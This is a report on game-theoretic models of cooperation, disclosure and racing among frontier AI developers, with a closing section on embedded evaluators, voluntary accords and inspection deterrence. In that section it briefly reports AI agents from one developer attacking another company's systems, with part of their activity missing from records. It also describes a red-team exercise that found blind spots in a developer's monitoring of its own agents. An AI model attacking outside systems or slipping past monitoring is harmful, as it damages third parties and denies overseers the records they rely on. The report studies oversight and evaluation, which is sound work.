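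Correlated costs can help the designer, because each developer's report then provides evidence about the other's type. Suppose the low type's cost is 10 and the two developers' types match 80 percent of the time. The designer can pay 4 to each of two low types, and charge a low type 26 when it shares with a high type. A low type breaks even on average, while a high type that pretends to be low will usually be charged 26. If high types pay 27 when they share with each other and 32 when they share with a low type, they do best by reporting honestly, and the scheme covers its costs on average. But few companies would sign up, because a low type would sometimes lose 16 in a year and the scheme could fail if the designer had the probabilities slightly wrong.

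### Evidence that developers can withhold but not forge

The mechanisms so far let any developer claim to be any type. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) studies mechanisms in which the claims a participant can make depend on its true type. For example, a developer might have low testing costs because it already owns a secure test facility. It could hide the facility and report high costs, but a developer without a facility could not show one to inspectors.

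If the designer gives the low type's discount only to developers that show such a facility, high types can no longer claim it. The scheme with payments of 10 and 40 then works even when a low type's cost is 10. Two high types pay 25 each, nobody gains by hiding a facility, and the designer needs no outside money. *Implementation with Partial Verification* (Singh and Wittman, 2001) similarly finds that partial verification may allow efficient trade between a buyer and a seller that would otherwise be impossible.

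The evidence must be something the developer tempted to lie doesn't have. If high types could prove their high costs with invoices from outside testers, they would withhold the invoices. The designer should therefore require proof from whoever asks for the discount.

The revelation principle can fail when developers can tell small lies but not large ones. Suppose developers have costs of 45, 35 or 20, and inspectors notice only large understatements, so a developer can claim the next cost below its own but no lower. The designer wants to charge developers with a cost of 45 a fee of 30, and all others 20. If everyone must report honestly, the designer has to charge 20 for a report of 35, and a developer with a cost of 45 will claim 35 to get the lower fee. The designer can get the fees it wants only by letting developers with a cost of 35 lie. It charges 30 for any report of 35 or more and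 20 for a report of 20. A developer with a cost of 35 then claims 20 and pays 20, while one with a cost of 45 cannot claim 20 and pays 30.

Green and Laffont's condition for the revelation principle to still hold is that if one type of developer can pass for a second, and the second for a third, then the first can also pass for the third. Singh and Wittman suggest that this condition may be too restrictive, and inspections that miss small exaggerations seem likely to violate it.

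### Schemes that do not depend on beliefs

The scheme in which the low type pays 17.5 also depends on what developers believe about each other. A high type is honest only if it thinks its competitor has at most a 62.5 percent chance of being a high type. If it has heard that its competitor just lost its test team, it may think the chance is much higher, in which case it will lie.

In the 2005 paper that gave robust mechanism design its name, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris studied when a designer can avoid relying on assumptions about what participants believe about each other. They looked for mechanisms in which each participant does best by reporting honestly if the others do, whatever everyone's types are. They showed that if the designer can add or remove money freely, such a mechanism can achieve any outcome that is achievable under every possible set of beliefs. This equivalence can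 fail if the budget has to balance.

In the facility example, suppose each of two high types pays 20, while in a mixed pair the high type pays 35 and the low type pays 20. No developer can gain by lying, even if it knows its competitor's type, and none pays more than testing alone would cost. The designer loses 10 when both are high types and keeps 5 when the pair is mixed, so it breaks even on average if each type is equally likely. If the budget had to balance every time and identical developers had to pay the same amount, the low type would have to pay 25 and would refuse.

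The designer therefore bears the risk of being wrong about the probabilities. Developers can also easily collude against the designer. For example, a mixed pair that reports two high types pays 40 instead of 55, so the designer loses 10 instead of keeping 5.

### Agreement without stated costs

Developers may refuse to report their costs to anyone. *Noncooperative Coordination via a Trading-based Auction* (Im, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2025) proposes TACo, a procedure that lets participants agree on one of several options without stating what each is worth to them. Participants take turns naming the option they currently prefer. Each time a participant names an option, that participant agrees to pay everyone else more if it wins, which makes the option less attractive to that participant and more attractive to the others.

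When the announcements start to repeat, the procedure reduces the size of each payment. It stops once every participant is nearly indifferent among the remaining options, which Im and colleagues prove always happens in a finite number of steps. The participants then settle all payments once.

Suppose a mixed pair uses the procedure to choose between separate testing and an equal split of the facility. The low type goes first, and each announcement commits the developer making it to pay the other 1 million more if the option it names is chosen. The low type names separate testing three times, and the high type names the facility three times. The high type has now promised to pay 3 million if they share, and the low type has promised to pay 3 million if they don't. Sharing would cost the low type 22 million and testing alone would cost it 23 million, so it switches to the facility. The facility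 opens, and the high type pays 28 million and the low type pays 22 million.

The pair has found the cheapest arrangement without a designer knowing either cost. But the low type would have paid only 20 if it had not taken part. Following the procedure is best for each participant at each step only once that participant has joined. Im and colleagues do not model participants who plan ahead. A high type could try to pay less by hiding how much it wants the facility.

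The announcements also reveal information. An observer who knows the rules could infer from the low type's switch that its cost of testing alone is between 19 and 21. The inference is harder in the full procedure, because participants pay in a traded asset, such as carbon credits, and how much each participant values that asset is private. A competitor might still learn a good deal from a long series of choices.

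Im and colleagues tested the procedure in 1,000 simulations of four aircraft choosing among 24 possible arrival orders. At least three quarters of the runs found the order with the lowest total cost, and the worst run's total was 20.3 percent higher. The median run took 53 steps. When the researchers stopped the procedure after five steps, the median total cost was 182.7 percent above the lowest possible. The simulated aircraft followed the rules, so the simulations tested how well the procedure works with honest participants but did not test whether companies would be honest.

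### A mediator that can only give advice

A designer might have no power to collect payments or require anyone to take part. *Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games* (Rogers and Roth, 2013) describes a mediator for this situation and compares it to a GPS device. Players can report their types and receive advice about which resources to use, but they can also lie, ignore the advice or never consult the mediator.

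A mediator that calculated a Nash equilibrium from the reports could give players a reason to lie. A false report might change the advice to everyone else, and a Nash equilibrium guarantees only that no player can gain by changing its own action alone. Rogers and Roth solve this with a form of differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single person's data has much effect on the result. The mediator simulates players moving one at a time to lower-cost resources, but it uses noisy counts of how many players are using each one. One player's report then has almost no effect on the advice to the others, so the player can gain very little by lying or ignoring its own advice.

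If the cost of each resource is between 0 and 1, the most a player can gain in this way is proportional to

L × [m(log n)^(5/2)/n]^(1/4),

where n is the number of players, m the number of resources and L the most resources that one player can use. With two resources and L equal to 1, the expression is about 0.96 for three players, 0.71 for a thousand and 0.19 for a million. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so only the trend is meaningful. For three developers, the formula gives almost no assurance.

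The formula also assumes that no player has much effect on anyone else's costs. But at the shared facility, a second user halves the first user's bill. The mediator would need a lot of noise to hide whether one of three developers had joined, and that noise would also keep a developer that followed its advice from knowing whether anyone would share the bill.

Even with a million players, the mediator recommends only arrangements that are close to equilibrium, and it makes no payments. It could help two high types use the facility together if they doubted each other, but it could not get a low type to join a high type under an equal split.

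## Whether revealing capabilities helps or harms cooperation

A shared evaluator that learns how capable each developer's models are must decide whether to tell the other developers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) showed that sharing this information can make a race more dangerous. Its model has no evaluator, but it compares races in which developers know different amounts about each other.

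In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each developer has a capability c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a developer down, so the one with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is called enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a developer as a disaster.

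### Three states of knowledge

Suppose two developers know neither their own capability nor the other's. If one cuts its safety by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s. But the cut also lowers its expected payoff by δ/2, because it would have won half the time anyway. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(2e). If that figure is above 1, both developers choose full safety.

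If each developer knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(1 + e), again capped at 1. A strong developer can be careful and still expect to win, while a weak one takes risks.

If both capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between them matters. To overtake, the follower must set its safety Δ below the leader's level, s. It would then get s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win, so the leader can stay ahead only by keeping s at or below Δ/e. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90 percent.

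The table gives the average risk of disaster with two developers, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Enmity | μ | No capability known | Each knows its own | Both public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When capabilities are private, only weak developers are careless, so a careless developer wins only if its rival is also weak. The probability of this falls in proportion to 1/μ² as μ grows. When capabilities are public, the leader is careless whenever the follower is close behind, and the probability of that falls only in proportion to 1/μ. Making capabilities public is safer in the fourth row because developers that mind losing less compete less intensely when the gap between them is small.

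The column with no risk at all is probably irrelevant, because it assumes that developers don't know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues argue that AI organisations are in effect ignorant of it, since they know their resources but not how hard the problem is. But today's frontier developers test their models constantly and have a fair idea of their own progress, so an evaluator can mostly choose only between the last two columns.

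### How much a small lead matters

In that model the developer with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They write about states racing for a dangerous military technology, but the model has the same structure. If k is capability minus safety, developer i beats developer j with probability

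e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ)),

where this e is the mathematical constant and not enmity. The parameter m is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 62 percent when it is 5, 73 percent when it is 10 and 99 percent when it is 50.

Cutting corners is less worthwhile when decisiveness (m) is low. If two developers know they are equally capable, cutting safety by δ raises a developer's chance of winning by mδ/4 but lowers its expected payoff by δ/2 through added risk. In equilibrium, each chooses a safety level of s = 2/(m × enmity), capped at 1. With enmity at 0.9, both take full precautions if m is below about 2.2. Their safety level falls to 0.44 when m is 5 and 0.22 when m is 10.

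Publishing capabilities therefore makes developers compete less if they discover they are far apart, but leads them to cut corners on safety if they discover they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, publishing capabilities is safer than keeping them private when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. The difference nearly disappears when m is very large, because their model then turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues, whose formulas put the risk at about 49 percent in both cases for the same μ and enmity.

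Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet Union boasted about its missile production without showing evidence, and the US Air Force believed that the United States was far behind. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented the buildup. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a rival only slightly ahead, and it made the United States hurry. These cases show that the model's logic is plausible, but they do not test it, since the researchers chose them as illustrations and much else differed between the two races.

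Nobody has measured m for frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing their results. If AI developers now believe that more compute brings predictable gains, they will behave as though m were high, whether or not they are right. An evaluator that published rankings would then have more reason to worry about closely matched companies.

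### When the loser can cause a disaster too

Only the winner's precautions matter in the basic version of both models. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this by letting overall safety be γ times the winner's safety level plus 1 − γ times the loser's, with γ between 0.5 and 1. In the case where nobody knows any capability, each developer's safety level is multiplied by

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − enmity),

unless it was already at the maximum. With γ at 0.5 and enmity at 0.9, a developer that would have chosen 0.8 now chooses 0.44. It still bears the full competitive cost of its precautions, but part of their benefit goes to its rival if the rival wins. The loser also tends to be the weaker developer, which is more inclined to take risks. Simulations with public capabilities show the same pattern, with more danger as the loser's share grows.

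Several AI developers test and deploy powerful models at the same time, so γ below 1 is probably more realistic than a race with one dangerous winner. A leader then has a reason to help a laggard with safety. It may also be worth identifying laggards to compensate them. *The IAEA Solution*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

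### Restraint between rivals that can watch each other

In the models so far, capability is revealed once, before anyone chooses. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time in response to what they see. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g. There is no danger until the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. From then on, a disaster that ends all profits arrives at a certain hazard rate. A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate exp(αA − βB), so its own progress helps it and its rival's hurts it. Each firm discounts future profits at rate r.

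Firms can race at full speed or pace, which means advancing no faster than safety once they reach it. Suppose the firms start equal and level with safety, and the hazard is a constant λ whenever the frontier is ahead of safety. Profits grow at g(α − β) without danger if both firms pace, and at α − β if both race, but racing may end those profits at any moment. When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is better for both firms, and then no equilibrium keeps them pacing.

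A higher cutoff comes from the case where one firm is level with safety and its rival is behind, racing to catch up. If the leader paces until the rival catches up, it avoids the hazard λ but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. When λ exceeds (1 − g)α, the leader slows down even though it expects a race later, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

Take α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With a hazard of 0.8, pacing and racing are therefore both equilibria. Per unit of initial profit, pacing is worth

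1/[r − g(α − β)] = 1/2.5 = 0.4,

and racing is worth

1/[r − (α − β) + λ] = 1/2.8 ≈ 0.357.

The firms are in an assurance game played over time. Both would do about 12 percent better by pacing, but neither can achieve this alone if it expects the other to race.

The firms also have to start pacing early enough. If the frontier is already ahead of safety, they must stop and wait, and while they wait their profits do not grow and the danger continues. In this example they will wait only if safety can catch up within about 0.1 time units, which means a gap of no more than 0.05. If the gap is larger, they race, even in the equilibrium with pacing.

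Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If g rises to 0.7, they fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and at a hazard of 0.8 pacing is the only remaining equilibrium. A shared facility that speeds up safety research could have this effect, although the model holds g fixed and doesn't include such a facility. The result is weaker if the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily as the frontier moves ahead of safety. Racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

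### How long progress can stay hidden

A rival cannot respond to progress that it cannot see. Suppose a model becomes visible only when its developer deploys it, L time units after building it. Firms can sustain pacing by agreeing that each will pace as long as the other appears to, and race forever once it sees a breach. A firm that cheats can race in secret for L units and build up a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts. In the example, cheating is worth

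(1 − e^(−2.3L))/2.3 + e^(−2.3L)/2.8.

The first term is the profit earned while the rival still paces, and the second is the profit after it starts to race. The total rises with L and reaches 0.4, the value of pacing, when e^(−2.3L) = 0.448, or L ≈ 0.35. Restraint can be sustained only if the delay is no more than about 0.35 time units.

| Hazard | Longest delay that restraint survives |
|---|---|
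| 0.4 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

A longer delay is tolerable when the race is more dangerous, because a developer that cheats has more to lose from the race that follows. These delays can't be converted into months, since the other numbers in the example are arbitrary too.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* concludes that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an evaluator embedded in each company. This would shorten the delay L but would not guarantee restraint, because both firms racing is an equilibrium at every positive delay. The calculation also assumes that a hidden AI model is harmless until its developer deploys it. If hidden models can cause disasters before deployment, the public has a stronger reason to want early disclosure than the calculation suggests.

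### Trust and the temptation to wait for proof

Faster news can make cooperation harder. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a related race in which a firm that stops can never start again, and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain level of technology, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

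Now suppose news of a stop arrives after a random delay. While it waits, the firm that stopped falls behind and remains exposed to the danger its rival creates. In a version of the model where the same trade-off holds at every date, racing forever is an equilibrium if news arrives at a rate below

rα/(λ − α + β).

With r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1, that rate is 1/15, so the average delay is 15 time units.

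Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that some firms never stop racing, and that nobody can tell in advance which ones. If each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is reasonable, meaning willing to stop, stopping can still be worthwhile because the race in this example is so dangerous. With these beliefs, and news that takes 3 time units on average to arrive, it is an equilibrium for reasonable firms to stop together at the start, but so is racing forever.

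If the delay falls to 1 unit, stopping together is no longer an equilibrium. Each firm would prefer to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, because the proof now comes quickly enough that the firm loses little by waiting, so neither stops. If the delay falls to half a unit, a firm can gain by stopping first, because a reasonable rival will follow almost immediately, so racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. A designer that improves monitoring only partway might therefore do harm when trust is low.

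Doubt about whether a rival is selfish can also support cooperation. When a prisoner's dilemma is repeated a fixed number of times and everyone knows that both players are selfish, neither cooperates in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. In 1982, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that if there is a small chance of facing a player who simply copies its opponent's last move, the number of rounds in which anyone defects stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts.

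The open library from earlier in the report shows why. Each developer there pays 50 a year if both contribute and 60 if neither does. If only one contributes, it pays 70 and the other pays 40. Suppose the game lasts N years, and the competitor either contributes in the first year and then copies the developer's previous choice, with probability q, or never contributes. A selfish developer could contribute until its competitor fails to, and stop in the final year regardless. Compared with never contributing, this saves 10(N − 1) against a copier and costs an extra 10 against a competitor that never contributes. It therefore lowers the developer's expected costs if q is above 1/N, or 10 percent over ten years.

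A selfish competitor can work this out too, so it has a reason to behave like a copier for most of the game. An evaluator that exposed it as selfish at the start would remove the doubt that kept both developers contributing. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, developers fear a type that never cooperates, so revealing that a rival is reasonable would help cooperation. The effect of revealing a company's character therefore depends on what its competitors already suspected. A reputation also takes time to become useful, so a developer that expects to win the race within two years gains little from one.

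### Capability, cost and conduct

These models reach different conclusions partly because they differ in what firms learn. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, firms learn about capability before making a single choice, so they cannot use the information to punish a breach. In the two papers by Fudenberg and Koh, firms see each other's conduct as it happens, so each can make its restraint depend on the other's.

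Making developers' costs public could save at most $2.5 million a year in the two-developer facility example, and it can also do harm. Suppose neither developer yet knows whether testing alone next year will cost it $45 million or $20 million, which are equally likely, and the facility costs $50 million. Each expects to pay $32.5 million on its own and $25 million if both share. If they sign a binding contract now, they pay $50 million in total. If both developers' costs become public first, a developer with the lower cost refuses to sign, and the expected total is at least $55 million. In 1971, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a similar loss that occurs when information arrives before people have had a chance to insure against what it reveals.

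| What developers learn | It can help when | It can harm when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | They are far apart | They are close and a small lead decides the race |
| Cost | It keeps a high type from opening the facility alone | It arrives before they have signed |
| Conduct | They can respond to a breach quickly | Each waits for proof that the other has stopped |

A score on a dangerous-capability test shows how strong a model is, and a series of scores shows how fast its developer has been moving. But to support the kind of restraint in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, competitors need to know only whether each developer has kept to the agreed pace. An evaluator could report that without publishing the scores.

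### Why developers may not volunteer the information

A designer might not need to require disclosure. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers who can prove their quality may reveal it voluntarily. Suppose an evaluator gives each developer a private safety score, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and customers pay more for higher scores. If nobody publishes, customers assume the average of 50, so every developer with more than 50 publishes. Customers then assume that silent developers average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until customers assume that a silent developer scored zero.

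Disclosure can stop before every developer publishes. Suppose publishing harms a developer as much as 10 extra points would help it, perhaps because the report exposes trade secrets. Then only developers with scores above 20 publish. Those that stay silent average 10, so for a developer at 20, the benefit of publishing just offsets the harm.

Customers may also be unsure whether a developer has a score to publish. If half of developers have not yet been tested and cannot prove it, customers judge a silent developer less harshly because it may have no score. Developers with scores below about 41 then stay silent. An evaluator could restore the pressure on them to publish, without revealing any results, by publishing a list of the companies it has tested.

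Getting developers to disclose their capabilities is harder than getting them to disclose their safety, because they may not all want to look more capable. A company may want investors to think its models are strong and regulators to think they are harmless. In the limit where the stronger developer always wins, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the leader and the laggard both do better when the gap between them is larger, unless enmity is at its maximum. The leader then has a reason to look stronger than it is, and the laggard may prefer to look weaker. When developers want to be seen differently, no single interpretation of silence is worst for all of them, so they are under less pressure to disclose.

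### Disclosure on condition

A developer may be willing to disclose its capabilities only if its competitor cannot exploit the information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, studies players who can make binding commitments that depend on each other's commitments. A player can promise to reveal its private information if the other does the same and also commits to an agreed response. For games in general, the paper proves that under certain conditions such players can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator.

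In the previous section, outside money was unnecessary when low types could show evidence to a designer. Conditional disclosure could achieve the same result without a designer. Suppose a low type can test alone for 10, and each developer commits to reveal proof of its costs if the other does. A mixed pair would then split the bill of 50 into 42.5 for the high type and 7.5 for the low type, so neither would pay more than it would to test alone.

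The players in DiGiovanni and Clifton's work are computer programs that can inspect one another's commitments. Companies cannot do this, and their boards can change their minds. A neutral evaluator could approximate such inspection by holding each company's evidence and releasing it only once both had signed the contract that relies on it. This works well for evidence about costs but less well for research methods, which a competitor cannot forget if the agreement later fails.

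### Choosing what each developer learns

In information design, the designer chooses who learns what, without changing the payoffs or rules. Much of the research concerns traffic, where telling every driver about a fast road congests it.

Suppose the shared cluster in Pigou's example is equally likely to have a good day, when its delay in days is still u, the fraction of jobs sent there, or a bad day, when its delay is u + 1. Other machines always take a day. If nobody knows which kind of day it is, half of the jobs go to the cluster and everyone expects to wait a day. If everyone knows, all the jobs go there on good days and none on bad days. Everyone still waits a day, so the information doesn't reduce the expected wait.

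If only half of the teams know, those teams use the cluster on good days and avoid it on bad ones, while half of the uninformed teams use it every day. Informed teams wait 0.875 days on average and uninformed teams wait 1, for an overall average of 0.94. As more teams learn, each informed team gains less, and the benefit disappears when everyone knows. In a related model, where groups of drivers receive different signals about the roads, Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar prove that a group's information gives it an advantage over another group only if it is smaller than a certain size.

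The designer can cut the average wait to about 0.90 days by advising teams privately. It tells about 65 percent of teams to use the cluster on good days and about 15 percent on bad days. A team told to stay away cannot gain by ignoring the advice, because the day is more likely to be bad and some jobs are on the cluster even on bad days. If the designer could assign the jobs itself, the average wait would be 0.875 days.

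Information can also make everyone worse off. Suppose each job has two stages, and each stage has a shared machine whose delay in days equals the fraction of jobs using it. A team can instead run either stage privately, which takes a day. At first, teams know of only two packages, each combining one shared machine with one private stage. They split evenly between the packages, and every job takes 1.5 days. Then the designer tells them that they can use both shared machines. Every team does so, because a shared machine never takes longer than running the stage privately. Each machine now takes a full day, so every job takes 2 days.

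Acemoglu, Makhdoumi, Malekian and Ozdaglar call this the informational Braess' paradox, after the original paradox in which adding a road to a network slows everyone down. They find that whether it can occur depends on the shape of the network. It is also less likely with three large developers than with many small teams, since a large developer notices when its own jobs delay one another.

### An evaluator that decides whom to tell

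None of these models includes a shared evaluator for competing AI developers, so what follows applies their results to one.

Such an evaluator has the best case for reporting conduct. It could tell every developer promptly when one of them exceeds an agreed pace, and otherwise confirm that all have kept to it. Without regular confirmation, developers cannot tell whether the evaluator found no violations or did not look. If trust is low, reports should also come quickly enough that a developer benefits from slowing down first. The next section covers how an evaluator would get the access it needs.

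Capability comparisons call for more caution. The evaluator can share them with a government but withhold them from competitors, who cut corners when they learn that they are close. If the evaluator told competitors only when they were far apart, those who understood the policy would infer from silence that they were close. To prevent this, the evaluator would also have to stay silent in some cases where they were far apart, and fix that rule before seeing any results. It would also need a way to convince developers that its staff would not leak the comparisons it withheld.

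The evaluator may also learn how dangerous the race is, and announcing this can end developers' restraint. In the earlier example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, suppose developers think the hazard is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. Racing is then worth about 0.387 on average, less than the 0.4 from pacing, so they have a reason to hold back. They still have that reason if the evaluator announces that the hazard is 0.8. If it announces 0.4, racing is worth 0.417, more than pacing, so they stop holding back.

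Both developers gain when the evaluator announces that the hazard is lower than they feared, because they had been holding back more than their own profits justified. People outside the companies may lose, because the hazard is no longer zero once developers stop holding back. Publishing only alarming results would not solve the problem, because developers would soon treat silence as good news. If the evaluator has to publish its findings, a speed limit that does not depend on developers' fear of losing profits would protect outsiders better.

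## Evaluators, verification and competition law: what can be enforced

An evaluator can tell developers that a competitor has broken an agreement only if that competitor gives it enough access to detect the breach. In 2026, most developers still decided for themselves how much access to give. The joint evaluation that OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2025 needed little access because it covered only released models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange information voluntarily. Enforcing rules for shared infrastructure requires evidence of what developers do internally and a penalty they cannot escape by leaving the agreement.

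### Promises and legal duties

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists its four voluntary commitments: companies should monitor their models with internal controls, appoint a team to oversee those controls, have an outside party assess them, and send the reports to an independent board committee. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord carries no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and sets no detailed standards for what an auditor must test. A company could therefore meet the outside assessment commitment by hiring an auditor to make a few easy checks.

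*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes some firmer obligations. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire a third party to audit their compliance each year. California's SB 53 requires developers to send a state office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their models. Regulators can check whether companies meet these obligations, but when a company writes its own framework, an audit may show only that it kept undemanding promises.

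The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could set more demanding standards. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight and now plan to model their own body on FINRA, which regulates US brokers. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and expulsion is a serious threat because US law requires most brokers to belong. Without a similar law for AI developers, a company that disliked a ruling could leave and keep operating.

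### What an embedded evaluator can see

Most outside evaluators have tested AI models through an external interface before release. They can see how a model responds, but not how its developer uses it internally or whether the developer's safeguards work. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators usually work at the company's offices and have similar access to internal systems, staff and documents as employees doing similar work. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise.

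Charnock and colleagues describe two earlier trials by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The system missed some agents' activity altogether, and METR thought an outsider without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have had trouble finding one of the flaws.

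The second trial followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and the research group Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. They used AI to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, at a cost of roughly $400,000. About 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and the evaluators could not query the model involved. So even a developer that wants to cooperate may lack the records an evaluator needs.

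An evaluator with less access has to rely more on what the company says. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had a version of Anthropic's risk report that included five passages omitted from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An embedded evaluator can compare such documents with what engineers say in interviews, then test the system directly.

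Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could eventually check whether developers keep promises about the pace of development. Such evaluators could also check whether a developer uses pooled compute for safety tests. But METR found that companies vary in how thoroughly they track their internal use of compute. A rule on the share of compute used for safety would first have to require good records, and evaluators would still face the problem of telling safety research from capability research.

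Companies can protect their secrets during such assessments by providing company laptops, restricting what evaluators take away and requiring a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor. Bank supervisors already use similar rules. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in lockable rooms with read-only access to a bank's systems, and some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that under strict rules, an evaluator could be less likely to carry secrets to a competitor than an employee who is free to change jobs. A waiting period would not help if the same person evaluated two competitors at once, so an evaluation organization shared by competitors might need a separate team for each.

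The arrangements made since October 2026 give evaluators more access but still limit it. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may question these publicly without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need its approval to publish.

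OpenAI signed agreements with its four outside evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Nobody can penalise OpenAI for the difference, a weakness of any enforcement scheme that relies on public pledges.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. A company that decides when to invite evaluators may invite them only when it expects a good result. Regular visits reduce that problem but give staff time to prepare, while unannounced visits are harder to arrange securely.

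### When inspection deters cheating

Suppose a developer could gain G by secretly diverting pooled compute to product research. If inspectors would catch it with probability q and it would then pay a penalty P, cheating does not pay when

qP > G.

If a developer gains $25 million a year by cheating and the penalty is $100 million, inspectors need to catch more than a quarter of cheaters to make cheating unprofitable. If the developer also has to give back its gain when caught, the threshold falls to one in five.

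Inspectors can also accuse honest developers by mistake. If this happens with probability f, cheating raises the chance of a penalty only by q − f, so deterrence requires (q − f)P > G. The table shows the smallest penalty that satisfies this condition and what it would cost an honest developer on average, in millions of dollars a year. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| Gain from cheating | Cheaters caught | Honest developers accused | Penalty needed | Average cost to an honest developer |
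|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40% | 10% | 83 | 8.3 |
| 75 | 40% | 10% | 250 | 25 |
| 75 | 90% | 2% | 85 | 1.7 |

The designer doesn't know what a developer would gain by cheating, so it has to set the penalty high enough to deter the largest gain it considers plausible. A penalty that large can drive away honest developers, who might be falsely accused. Two high types in the earlier example each save 20 by sharing the facility, so neither would join if it expected to lose 25 a year to false accusations. Better inspections allow a much smaller penalty, which is a good reason to spend money on access and records.

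A voluntary body also cannot impose a penalty larger than membership is worth to the developer being punished. If a developer saves 20 a year at the facility and expects to use it for three more years, it would rather leave than pay a fine of more than about 60. The designer could ask for a deposit when the developer joins and keep it after a proven breach. This works best if the developer pays the deposit before it knows how tempting cheating will be.

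Even a large deposit may not deter a developer that expects to win the race within a few months. The inspection condition also includes only the developer's gain. If cheating could cause a catastrophe, the developer might be unable to pay for the damage, and the public would care more about stopping the breach than about punishing it later.

### Growing compute leaves less time to respond

When nobody can impose a fine, the only penalty for cheating may be that the other side stops cooperating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this case with two countries that agree to pause AI development. The leader starts six months ahead of the follower. In the paper's main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly continues gets 3.2, unless the other finds out in time and both return to racing, which gives each 1.0.

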